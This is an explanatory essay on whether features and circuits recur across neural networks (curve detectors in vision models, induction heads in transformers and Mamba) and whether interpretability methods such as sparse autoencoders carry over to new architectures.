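# Do Features and Circuits That Recur Across Neural Networks Predict That Interpretability Methods Will Carry Over?

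## What is meant by universality, and what it would take for a method to carry over

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts until the program does its task well. People design the training process and the architecture, which is the layout of the computation, but they do not write the weights and usually do not know how the trained network solves its task. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out. They look inside a trained network for parts with recognisable jobs, and they test a guess about a part by changing it and observing the effect on the output. This test is called a causal intervention.

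Interpreting a neural network is slow work, and researchers usually do it one network at a time. Its wider value depends on how much different networks have in common inside. Similar parts recur in networks that started training from different random weights, and the conjecture that this happens in general is called universality. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that the vast majority of research in the field has dealt with three families of model: convolutional networks for images, and the BERT and GPT families for text. Architectures change over the years, and future frontier systems may use something else. Whether today's methods would work on those systems is a separate question from whether the same parts would turn up in them.

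### Neurons, features and circuits

A network processes its input in layers, and most layers contain neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. The output is the neuron's activation. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel, a floppy ear or the fact that a text is in French. Researchers usually treat a feature as a direction in activation space, so that a weighted sum of the neurons' activations gives the feature's strength. In the simplest case the direction is a single neuron, so its activation alone measures the feature. But often the direction combines several neurons, and one neuron can respond to several features. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and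 colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image classifier InceptionV1, describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

They explain such mixed neurons by superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has neurons. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than keeping a separate car detector. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A layer can store many features this way because a space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Superposition makes the network harder to interpret, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five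 meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, wheel and window detectors that feed into a car detector form a small circuit. Olah and his co-authors also trace a larger circuit through four layers, in which one pathway detects dog heads facing left and another detects dog heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and a later set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. In work on language models, the components are more often whole blocks of the network than single features.

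### The residual stream and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each. In a transformer, the architecture behind the GPT models, every layer contains an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which contains the neurons. Each part adds its output to the token's vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a probability for every possible next token. Mamba, a newer architecture without attention, also adds each layer's output to a running vector, so a tool that reads the residual stream can be attached to either architecture.

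Because of superposition, the individual numbers in that vector rarely mean anything by themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to pull the features apart. As Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write it, the SAE encodes an activation *h* and then rebuilds it:

$$f(h) = g(W_{enc}\,h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}\,f(h) + b_{dec}$$

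Here *f(h)* is a much longer list than *h*, and *g* is a non-linear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The matrix *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the dictionary, which holds one direction for each entry of *f(h)*. The SAE rebuilds *h* as a sum of the few directions whose entries in *f(h)* are not zero. Training minimises the squared error between *h* and its reconstruction, plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in *f(h)*. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy its input, because *f(h)* is longer than *h*.

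Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent, and a latent may not be a feature of the model. SAEs reconstruct activations imperfectly and probably miss many rare concepts. Rai and his colleagues also report that researchers worry some latents reflect patterns in the SAE's training text that the model itself never uses. With an older tool, the probe, the researcher picks a property in advance and trains a simple classifier to detect it in the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

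### How architectures move information between tokens

In a transformer, each attention head scores the current token against every earlier one and brings in a weighted mix of what those tokens hold. A state-space model such as Mamba carries the past forward in a fixed-size state, which each new token partly overwrites, so it can't look back at all the earlier tokens directly. Mamba also adds a short convolution that blends each token with the few just before it. A hybrid stacks layers of both kinds, so some layers can look up an exact earlier token while the rest work from the compressed state. A mixture-of-experts model usually moves information between tokens as an ordinary transformer does, but its feed-forward part is split into many separate blocks, and a router sends each token to a few of them, so different tokens pass through different neurons. Diffusion language models start with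 a stretch of masked or noisy tokens and refine all of it over repeated passes instead of working from left to right, and each token can generally draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

The more a method depends on the part that has changed, the more these differences matter to it. One way to explain a transformer is to inspect which tokens a head attends to, but Mamba has nothing directly comparable to inspect.

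### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* made three claims that much of the field later took as its starting point. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that features connect through weights to form circuits. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative, and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which are still accepted and one of which proved badly wrong.

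"Zoom In" offers less evidence for universality than for its other claims, and it describes that evidence as anecdotal. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, seemed to form in several vision architectures. Better evidence would require researchers to characterise the features first, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them. Showing that two neurons in two networks fire on the same images would not be enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dogs' bodies would often do that despite being importantly different.

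How far the universality claim holds determines what kind of research makes sense. If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and consult it for each new model. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and, in the essay's phrase, "hope they stop changing every year". The essay also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others have to be learned again.

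In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguish two forms of the universality hypothesis. Strong universality holds that the same features and circuits arise in all models trained in similar ways. Weak universality holds that models share underlying principles, but that each model implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. To test the hypothesis, the researchers trained small networks to combine the elements of mathematical groups, a family of tasks whose simplest member is addition on a clock face. Across seven groups and two architectures, every network they analyzed used a version of one algorithm, which turns each element into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. But a group has several suitable sets of matrices, and networks that differed only in their random starting point used different sets, and different numbers of them. The researchers interpreted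 these results as evidence for the weak form and against the strong one in tiny networks on an artificial task. They left it to later work to establish whether the same holds for large models on practical tasks.

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, restate both as formal hypotheses that differ in scope. Their weak form explicitly allows features and circuits to vary with the architecture. Their strong form covers models with similar tasks, data and training techniques, and does not mention architecture. The claim in *Zoom In* is broader than either because it extends across tasks. Confirming "universality" for two training runs of one model tests very little of that claim.

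### Levels of similarity and ways to differ

"Similar" also needs unpacking. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, distinguish four levels, in the spirit of the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis:

- Functional universality concerns behaviour alone. Do two networks predict the same next token?
- Algorithmic universality concerns the steps. Do all transformers that learn to sort strings learn the same sorting algorithm?
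- Representational universality concerns the information a network holds. Does every network keep track of how far into the text a token stands?
- Implementation universality concerns individual components. Does each network have its own neuron for French text, or its own induction head (an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it)?

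Two networks that match at one level may differ at another. They can give identical answers but compute them differently. The group-composition networks shared an algorithm but used different parts to carry it out. Two networks may also both represent a token's position, but along unrelated directions. At every level, the match can range from strict mathematical equivalence to a loose resemblance.

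Researchers comparing models also have to state whether the models differ in seed (the random starting point of a training run), size, architecture, data and their order, or details of training such as the optimiser. Gurnee and colleagues varied the seed because they reasoned that this is the smallest change available and so gives a rough ceiling for the similarity to expect under larger changes. That ceiling was low for individual neurons, of which 1 to 5 per cent recurred across seeds.

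Larger changes between models usually include the smaller ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a transformer with Mamba in *Towards Universality*, and they point out that two architectures can't share the same starting weights or the same path through training. Any comparison of architectures is therefore also a comparison of seeds, and if it uses SAEs, the randomness of SAE training adds further differences. To isolate the effect of architecture, one needs to know how much two SAE dictionaries trained on the same model disagree, and how much two models of the same architecture disagree when trained from different seeds.

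### Findings, trained artefacts and procedures

Three things might carry over from earlier work to a model with an architecture nobody has studied. The first is a finding, for instance that the model contains a certain circuit. The second is a trained artefact, such as a dictionary or probe that was fitted to an old model but still reads the new one correctly. The third is a procedure, such as a recipe for training a dictionary, which may work on the new model even if the old dictionary is useless there. Sharkey and colleagues already separate the transfer of methods from the transfer of conclusions. It helps to divide methods further into procedures and trained artefacts, because the word "method" covers both.

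Wang and colleagues applied a procedure developed on one architecture to another. They trained 12 dictionaries on the transformer Pythia-160M, one per layer, and then 24 new ones on the deeper Mamba model, so the dictionaries themselves were not carried over. They also reported a finding that spans both architectures, that Mamba's induction circuits resemble those of transformers.

Recurrence bears most directly on whether findings carry over. Each time a circuit turns up in a new kind of network, it becomes more reasonable to expect it in the next, provided the networks differ enough for the repetition to be informative. Pythia and Mamba have quite different architectures, but they learned from the same dataset and use the same tokenizer, which may explain some of their similarities.

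Even perfect recurrence would not be enough for an artefact, such as a trained dictionary, to carry over. Suppose we rotate a transformer's residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to cancel the rotation. Apart from some details of normalisation, the model is the same, with the same features and circuits, but a dictionary trained before the rotation now has the wrong directions. Nothing makes separately trained networks share a coordinate system. Pythia-160M and that Mamba model both use vectors of 768 numbers, so a dictionary trained on one would fit the other in shape, but its entries would not necessarily mean the same thing. Using it on the other model would first require a translation between the two spaces.

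Shared features are an even weaker guide to whether a procedure will carry over. An SAE relies on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions from a large set. Two networks with no features in common could both satisfy it, and the procedure would then work on both. A network might also represent a familiar property in a form that the procedure cannot detect. Rai and colleagues mention gated recurrent networks, an older design, that were found to encode the tokens of a sequence by the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction. Recurrence can still count in a procedure's favour, since features that reappear as directions in several architectures suggest that the assumption is not specific to transformers.

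Whether a procedure carries over also depends on what counts as working. An SAE will produce a dictionary for almost any set of activations, and many of its latents may look meaningful. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing the parts and validating the descriptions. They define understanding as knowing mechanisms well enough to predict behaviour or achieve another practical goal. By that standard, a procedure has carried over only once its output has passed a test on the new model, for example a causal intervention that has the predicted effect.

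The distinction affects an argument that both Chughtai and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues make about research priorities. They reason that if universality is false, detailed manual study of particular circuits is less useful, and effort should move to scalable, automated techniques that researchers can apply directly to whichever model matters. That advice is sensible as far as findings go, but it assumes that the automated techniques will work on models that share few features with the ones they were developed on. Neither the weak nor the strong hypothesis is enough to determine whether they will.

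## Curve detectors and other recurring features in vision networks

Much of the early evidence that separately trained networks develop the same features came from image classifiers. Researchers have studied one of these features, the curve detector, in unusual depth. A curve detector is a neuron that responds to a curved line or boundary at a particular orientation. The image classifier InceptionV1 has ten of them in a layer called 3b, each for a different orientation, and together they cover most of the full 360 degrees. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grids of weights at every position in an image, and each detector can respond to its curve anywhere in the image. The network learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its training rewarded only correct labels and never curve detection directly.

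### How researchers identified curve detectors

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) first used feature visualisation to find the images that most excite each neuron. This procedure starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise one neuron's activation. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers also rewarded variety among the images. Because the procedure only makes changes that raise the activation, the images show what drives the neuron, while photographs that happen to excite it would not show this.

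An optimised image is an extreme case, so Nick Cammarata tested one of the neurons on ordinary photographs. Without seeing the activations, he sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. Strong activations corresponded well to curves. But the neuron fires in only 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the weak cases. When the researchers weighted each activation by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and a closer look revealed faint curves in many images he had labelled as unrelated. The label "curve detector" is therefore very secure for strong activations and somewhat less so for weak ones.

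They also measured how each neuron's activation depends on orientation. When they rotated a photograph that excited one detector, its activation faded and the detector for the next orientation became active. They used artificial drawings for finer control. Simple curves pushed activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp corners had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. One weakness was that barely visible changes to a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

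### How earlier layers produce them

All of these tests look only at a neuron's inputs and outputs. Olah and colleagues also examine the weights that lead into it. A simpler curve detector in the layer before connects to a detector in 3b through a five-by-five grid of weights. If the two have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid trace out the curve. The 3b detector therefore fires when the earlier one detects a short piece of curve, aligned with the tangent, at each point along the longer curve. Simple detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the 3b detector.

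Line detectors contribute by the same rule, with positive weights wherever their line would be tangent to the curve. Edge filters in the first layers combine to form the line detectors and the simplest curve detectors.

If this account is right, someone who knows it should be able to build a curve detector without training. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this by setting the weights of a small network by hand. Their hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves of various radii and orientations in roughly the same way as the trained ones, but handled colour and texture less well. Few claims about the inside of a neural network have passed such a demanding test, but it covered only one network, and there is much less evidence about others.

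### Which networks have them

Olah and his co-authors show curve detectors from four networks: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also mention seeing a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3 and in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs. *Curve Detectors* goes further, claiming that every vision model its authors explored in detail has curve detectors. In both cases the researchers judged the match by looking at the neurons' preferred images and gave no numerical measure of similarity. They ran the hand-labelling and drawn-curve tests on InceptionV1, and planned a separate article on how the curve family compares across models.

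The evidence is better for a less intuitive feature, the high-low frequency detector. It responds to fine texture on one side of its field of view and smooth or coarse texture on the other, as where a sharp object meets a blurred background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies fifteen such neurons in layer 3a of InceptionV1. Neurons in later layers use them mainly to find the boundaries of objects. The researchers had not expected this feature, so it's harder to argue that they found it only because they were looking for it.

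To see how the network computes the feature, the researchers factorised the weights into these neurons, approximating the full table of weights with a few simple patterns. This produced two components, a group of earlier neurons for fine texture and a group for coarse texture. Each detector combines the two groups in a different spatial arrangement, with one group exciting the detector where the other inhibits it. The researchers then found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through each network. When they factorised the weights in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50, they found the same two components in nearly mirror-image arrangements.

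This comes close to the standard in *Zoom In* of matching weights as well as features. But the circuit is only one step deep, and the researchers made the comparison partly by eye. In the AlexNet trained on Places, they claim to have found only some candidates.

### Matching whole layers

Finding a familiar neuron in a new network doesn't show how much of that network is unfamiliar. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had already tried to measure this by comparing every unit in a layer. They trained four networks similar to AlexNet on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. All four reached between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent accuracy. The researchers then ran the same validation images through the networks and correlated each unit's activations with those of every unit in the same layer of another network.

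Some units had nearly perfect counterparts. Others had none, and the share without a match above a correlation of 0.5 depended heavily on the layer:

| Convolutional layer | Units with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet are in its second convolutional layer, where most units in Li's networks still had a counterpart.

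A unit without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. One network might represent faces with six units and another with five, and the two sets could cover the same subspace (the same range of combined activations) even though the units don't match one to one. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from the units in the other, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. Predicting one unit reasonably well took an average of 4.7 units in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. Small groups of units therefore recur together even where the individual units do not.

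In layers three to five the map predicted poorly even without the penalty, and the researchers did not fully understand why. The deeper layers might contain features unique to each network, or a linear map trained this way might be the wrong tool for finding what the networks share. So the 92 per cent in the table describes single units, and I don't think it measures the proportion of features that failed to recur.

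Later work on InceptionV1 shows that inspecting single neurons can miss features. The ten detectors in 3b leave gaps in the circle of orientations, which *Curve Detectors* explained partly by neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and found further curve detectors that fill gaps between the neurons. These detectors are directions in activation space that no single neuron represents, so comparing neurons between InceptionV1 and another network would have missed them. The result also bears on whether methods carry over, because researchers had mostly used sparse autoencoders on language models, and here the method found more members of a known family of features in a convolutional network.

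### Common units in classifiers, generators and transformers

Li's four networks shared an architecture, a dataset and a task. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) reports a search across eight much more varied models. Five analyse images. One of these was trained on images with class labels, one on images with captions and three on unlabelled images. Two of the five are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The other three of the eight models are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images from random numbers.

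A GAN does not take a photograph as input, so the researchers recorded its activations while it generated 1,600 images, then passed those images to the other models. They correlated units over all images and positions, and counted two units as a match if each was among the other's five most correlated units. They kept a generator unit in the final dictionary only if it had a match in every other model. After merging near-duplicates, they typically had around 50 concepts for each dataset, including object parts such as heads and hands as well as colours, contours and shading.

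Fifty matches is a small number for networks with thousands of units, although requiring a match in every model is strict. The method can also pair units for the wrong reason. In one example, the matched units in two models both fire where a dog's tongue would normally be, even though the tongue is not visible. They may be detecting a typical tongue position or the surrounding face. Olah and colleagues had warned about this kind of false match.

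The 2023 method failed on diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it. The researchers guessed that in a model that works in many steps, the partly finished image determines each step more than any particular unit does. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) succeeded with diffusion transformers that generate an image in one step, which fits that guess. They matched these generators with three families of vision transformer (OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio) that ranged from about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. This time, a pair of neurons counted only if each was the other's closest match.

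The number of matched neurons grew with the total number of neurons *N* roughly as *N*<sup>α</sup>, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. *N* rises about fifteenfold, from 40,000 in the smallest models to 600,000 in the largest. With these exponents, the number of matches would grow by a factor of about four to seven, and their share of all neurons would fall to between a quarter and a half of its starting value. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no trend, so the growth does not come from having more neurons to choose from. However, the matching rule sets no minimum correlation, so the counts can't be compared directly with Li's. The researchers also describe a failure case, DINOv3, the successor to one of the families that worked.

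They explain the falling share by superposition. Their model ranks features by importance and assumes that the importance of the feature at rank *r* falls off as *w<sub>r</sub>* ∝ *r*<sup>−β</sup>, with β greater than 1. A score *s<sub>r</sub>* measures how cleanly the best neuron for that feature isolates it from others. The network then divides a limited budget, proportional to *N*, so as to maximise the benefit:

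$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r w_r \log(1+s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N$$

Here κ is a constant, and the logarithm makes the benefit of cleaning a neuron further shrink as the neuron gets cleaner. In the solution, features above a certain rank get fairly clean neurons and the rest stay mixed together. The number of neurons clean enough to match across networks grows as *N*<sup>1/β</sup>, which is slower than *N*. The observed exponents would require a β between about 1.4 and 2.

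The model predicts that matched neurons should become purer as networks grow, while unmatched neurons should not. Dravid and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asking whether they shared one visual feature. In OpenCLIP, the proportion of neurons that passed this test rose with network size among matched neurons and fell among unmatched ones. This supports the view that a minority of neurons are both pure and shared across networks. It doesn't establish that the mixed neurons also contain shared features, because the model assumes a common set of features.

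### Do image statistics explain the recurrence?

Regularities in photographs may explain much of this recurrence. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar except at edges, and edges tend to continue smoothly. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a sparse dictionary, much like an SAE's, on patches of natural images, without a deep network or labels. Its entries became small oriented edge filters, very like those in the first layer of image classifiers. If almost any economical description of photographs contains edge filters, their presence in two networks is weak evidence that the networks are alike in other ways. Curves could be the next most useful thing to detect once edges are available. Neuroscientists believe that animal brains also have curve detectors, as one would expect if they arise from regularities in the visual world. Li's table also fits this explanation, since matches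 are most common in the first layer.

Defenders of universality can reply that the best-studied features lie several layers above the edge filters. A curve detector in layer 3b depends on a chain of simpler detectors, and high-low frequency detectors surprised the people who found them. The object parts in *Rosetta Neurons* are even less like what sparse coding of small patches would produce.

I find this reply only partly convincing. It shows that recurrence goes beyond edge filters, but high-low frequency detectors sit about a third of the way through their networks, and *Curve Detectors* places curve detectors only a couple of convolutional layers deep. Heads and hands are also regularities of photographs, and most of the models in *Rosetta Neurons* learned from ImageNet, so they had seen the same regularities. The match with CLIP is more informative because CLIP learned from captioned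 images from the web, but *Rosetta Neurons* still attributes the shared concepts to the structure of the visual world. The untrained networks in the 2026 study cannot rule out image statistics as the cause, because networks pick up those statistics through training. A better test would be to train networks on images with deliberately different statistics. The article on high-low frequency detectors acknowledges that an artificial dataset might not produce them.

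If image statistics are the main cause of the recurrence, a researcher could reasonably expect to find curve detectors in a new architecture trained on photographs. Olah and his co-authors showed them only in convolutional networks, so a careful search in vision transformers would test that expectation. The same explanation gives no reason to expect any particular feature in language models, because text has different regularities.

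It is also a poor guide to whether the original methods will keep working. The work on curve detectors relied on neurons that could be interpreted one at a time, and the 2026 counts suggest that such neurons make up a smaller share of the neurons in larger models.

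## Induction heads in transformers and their counterpart in Mamba

After a story has mentioned a Mrs Dursley, a language model that reads "Mrs" again can use the earlier mention to predict "Dursley". Transformers make such predictions with a small circuit of attention heads. Researchers have found this circuit in models of many sizes, and it is probably the best-known candidate for a universal part of language models. Mamba has no attention heads, so we can use it to test whether the same computation can recur in a network without them.

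### Induction on one short sequence

When a text contains token A followed by token B, and A occurs again later, the model should raise the probability that B comes next. In the simplest version of the circuit, two attention heads in different layers do this.

Each head has a matching part and a copying part. The matching part multiplies the current token's vector, *x<sub>i</sub>*, by one matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vector of every token so far, *x<sub>j</sub>*, by another matrix to get a key. The better a key fits the query, the more weight *a<sub>ij</sub>* that token receives. The copying part determines what the head takes from the tokens it attends to. Apart from a scaling factor,

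$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big((W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)\big), \qquad \mathrm{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. On the sequence A B … A, the two heads work as follows:

1. At B, a previous-token head attends to the token just before it, which is A, and adds A's identity to B's residual stream. B's vector now records which token it is and which token came before it.
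2. At the later A, a head in a higher layer forms a query from A's identity. The key at B contains the identity of the token before B, which is also A, so the two match and the head attends to B. This is the induction head.
3. The induction head's copying part raises the score of B as the next token.

The heads match tokens by identity rather than storing a list of word pairs, so the circuit also works for pairs that never occurred in training. It needs two attention layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, B and the later A initially share no information. An earlier layer has to copy A's identity to B before a later layer can match it with the later A.

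Some transformers find B differently. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of a second method in GPT-2. At the later A, a head in an earlier layer attends to the first A and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This method works only in models that add positional information to the residual stream, and many do not.

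Tracing the weights is much harder in large models, so Olsson and her co-authors identify induction heads by what they do on a repeated random sequence of tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it must raise that token's score. The second condition is needed because a few heads in their models with more than 16 layers attended to the right token but lowered its score. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads back to the training examples behind them, found that a measure based only on the first condition was worse at identifying the examples that promote induction.

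### A sudden change during training

Olsson and her co-authors asked whether induction heads explain in-context learning in general. They defined in-context learning as predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss (prediction error) between the 50th and 500th tokens. They examined 34 transformers, from one-layer models without feed-forward parts to a model with 13 billion parameters, and saved snapshots throughout training.

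In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly within the first few billion training tokens. The loss difference used to measure it rose from less than 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4 and stayed there regardless of model size. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the change caused a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models never developed induction heads, and their in-context learning barely improved.

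The effect on individual words fits this explanation. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

This is a correlation, so the researchers also changed the architecture. They let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, in a proportion that training could adjust:

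$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. The key at B can now contain A without help from an earlier layer, so a single layer should be enough for induction. One-layer models with this modification went through the sudden change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than they did without the modification.

The most direct evidence came from removing heads from trained models one at a time. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. The results of removal are easy to interpret in these models because their in-context learning is essentially a sum of contributions from separate heads. Feed-forward layers complicate this because in-context learning can also come from their interaction with attention.

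The researchers did no removal experiments on the large models. Their evidence there was the matching timing, based on only about 15 snapshots per model, and examples of induction heads that do more than copy. One head in their 40-layer model attends to the corresponding next word across English, French and German, although it also copies random sequences. Such heads show that induction could support more abstract learning, but not how much of it they provide. Olsson and her colleagues also suggest a rival explanation, that the sudden change may be the point at which a model learns to combine layers at all, which would produce induction heads and other useful circuits together.

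Later work has not settled whether induction heads provide most of the in-context learning in large transformers, although their existence there is much better established. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes the causal evidence as coming from the attention-only model and the mechanism in larger models as more complex. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* found that some heads' induction scores rose as others fell in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, whereas they mostly moved together in a 14-million-parameter version. If heads compensate for one another, the effect of removing one may understate its importance.

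### How Mamba performs induction

Besides comparing features, Wang and colleagues traced induction through the 24 layers of Mamba-130M. In each layer, the short convolution covers the current token and the three before it, and its result updates the layer's state:

$$c_i = \mathrm{SiLU}\big(\mathrm{Conv}(x_i, x_{i-1}, x_{i-2}, x_{i-3})\big), \qquad h_i = F_a(c_i)\circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

SiLU is a non-linear function, *c<sub>i</sub>* is the blended input and *h<sub>i</sub>* is the state after token *i*. *F<sub>a</sub>* controls how much of the old state the layer keeps, and *F<sub>b</sub>* determines what it adds. The layer produces its output by reading the state with a vector that it also computes from *c<sub>i</sub>*.

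The researchers used path patching, a causal intervention that replaces one activation with its value from a different input and lets the change reach the output only along chosen paths. They ran the model on random sequences of the form A B … A and on copies with B replaced by another token. Then they moved activations from the altered run into the original one and recorded how far the model's score for B fell. They repeated this with gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two As.

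They first replaced the state just before the later A. Replacing it in layer 17 lowered the score of B by 8 to 10 points, while replacing it in layer 20 changed the score by at most 2. The researchers describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, though layer 12 also lowered the score by about 2 points at the two longest gaps.

Next they tested which token had put the information into layer 17's state. Replacing the blended input at A or B had no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9 to 17 points. Before the same layer's convolution, the information was still at A's and B's own positions, and replacing the input at either one lowered the score by about 8 to 15 points. So the convolution combines A and B from their separate positions and passes the pair to the state at the token after B.

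Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif. It is odd because the convolution's window already covers both tokens when the model reaches B. They do not know why the delay arises, but they saw it again in early work on another task, in which the model names the person who receives an object. They write in one sentence that the merging happens at B, but their measurements clearly show that it happens at the next token.

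Call that next token C. On the sequence A B C … A, Mamba then works like this:

1. At B, the convolution in layer 17 covers both A and B, but the layer adds nothing to the state that matters for the later prediction.
2. At C, the window still covers A and B. The convolution blends them, and the layer writes the pair into its state.
3. Each following token partly overwrites the state, but the pair survives for at least 128 tokens.
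4. At the later A, the layer reads the state with a vector that depends on A. This retrieves B and raises its score.

Both architectures therefore join two neighbouring tokens, store them so that A leads to B, and look up the pair when A returns. They differ in almost everything else:

| | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| What joins A and B | A previous-token head | The short convolution in layer 17 |
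| Where they come together | At B | At the token after B |
| What holds the pair | B's own vector, which stays available | A fixed-size state, which later tokens partly overwrite |
| How the later A finds it | An induction head matches a query to a key | The layer reads its state with a vector computed from A |
| Layers involved | Two | Mainly one |

The evidence for the Mamba column is detailed, but it comes from one small model on random sequences. Wang and his co-authors also acknowledge that they judged the two circuits to be alike by qualitative comparison and did not measure their similarity.

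### Associative recall in seven architectures

*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this result, stating that most state-space models do not use induction to solve a very similar task, associative recall. In this task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and must give the matching value. For example, the answer after "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is 3.

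The researchers trained small two-layer models of seven architectures on lists of 32 key-value pairs. To find out how each model solved the task, they corrupted the relevant key, which made the model fail, and then restored the original vector at one position between the two layers. If restoring it at the value's position corrects the answer, the first layer must have moved the key's identity to the value, as a previous-token head does, and the researchers count this as induction. If the answer is corrected only when the vector is restored at the final query, the first layer has already found the answer, which they call direct retrieval.

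| Architecture | Probability of the right answer, largest models | Mechanism on this test |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | Induction |
| Based | 98.5% | Induction |
| Mamba | 90.3% | Direct retrieval |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | Direct retrieval |
| Hyena | 29.9% | Direct retrieval |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | Did not learn the task |
| H3 | 1.0% | Did not learn the task |

The Based architecture alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a variant of attention that uses less compute and keeps a fixed-size state. The convolution and the lookup happen in different layers, so a test between the layers can detect the intermediate step. Mamba does both within a single layer, so this test cannot detect that step.

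Arora and her colleagues then repeated the intervention inside Mamba's layers, just after the convolution. Of the ten trained models that had learned the task at all well, one moved the key's identity to the value, and the other nine moved it to the next key in the list, the token after the value. Wang and colleagues had found the same delay in Mamba-130M, although Arora's paper does not cite theirs. Arora and her colleagues concluded that Mamba performs induction after all.

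The two papers agree on the mechanism, even though they used different interventions and one model learned from ordinary text while the others learned only from artificial lists. Wang and colleagues stress that the algorithm is the same, while Arora and colleagues stress that models with similar accuracy can differ substantially inside. Both are right, the first about the algorithm and the second about its implementation. The difference also matters in practice, since a one-layer Mamba reached 96 per cent accuracy on this task, while a one-layer transformer failed to learn it.

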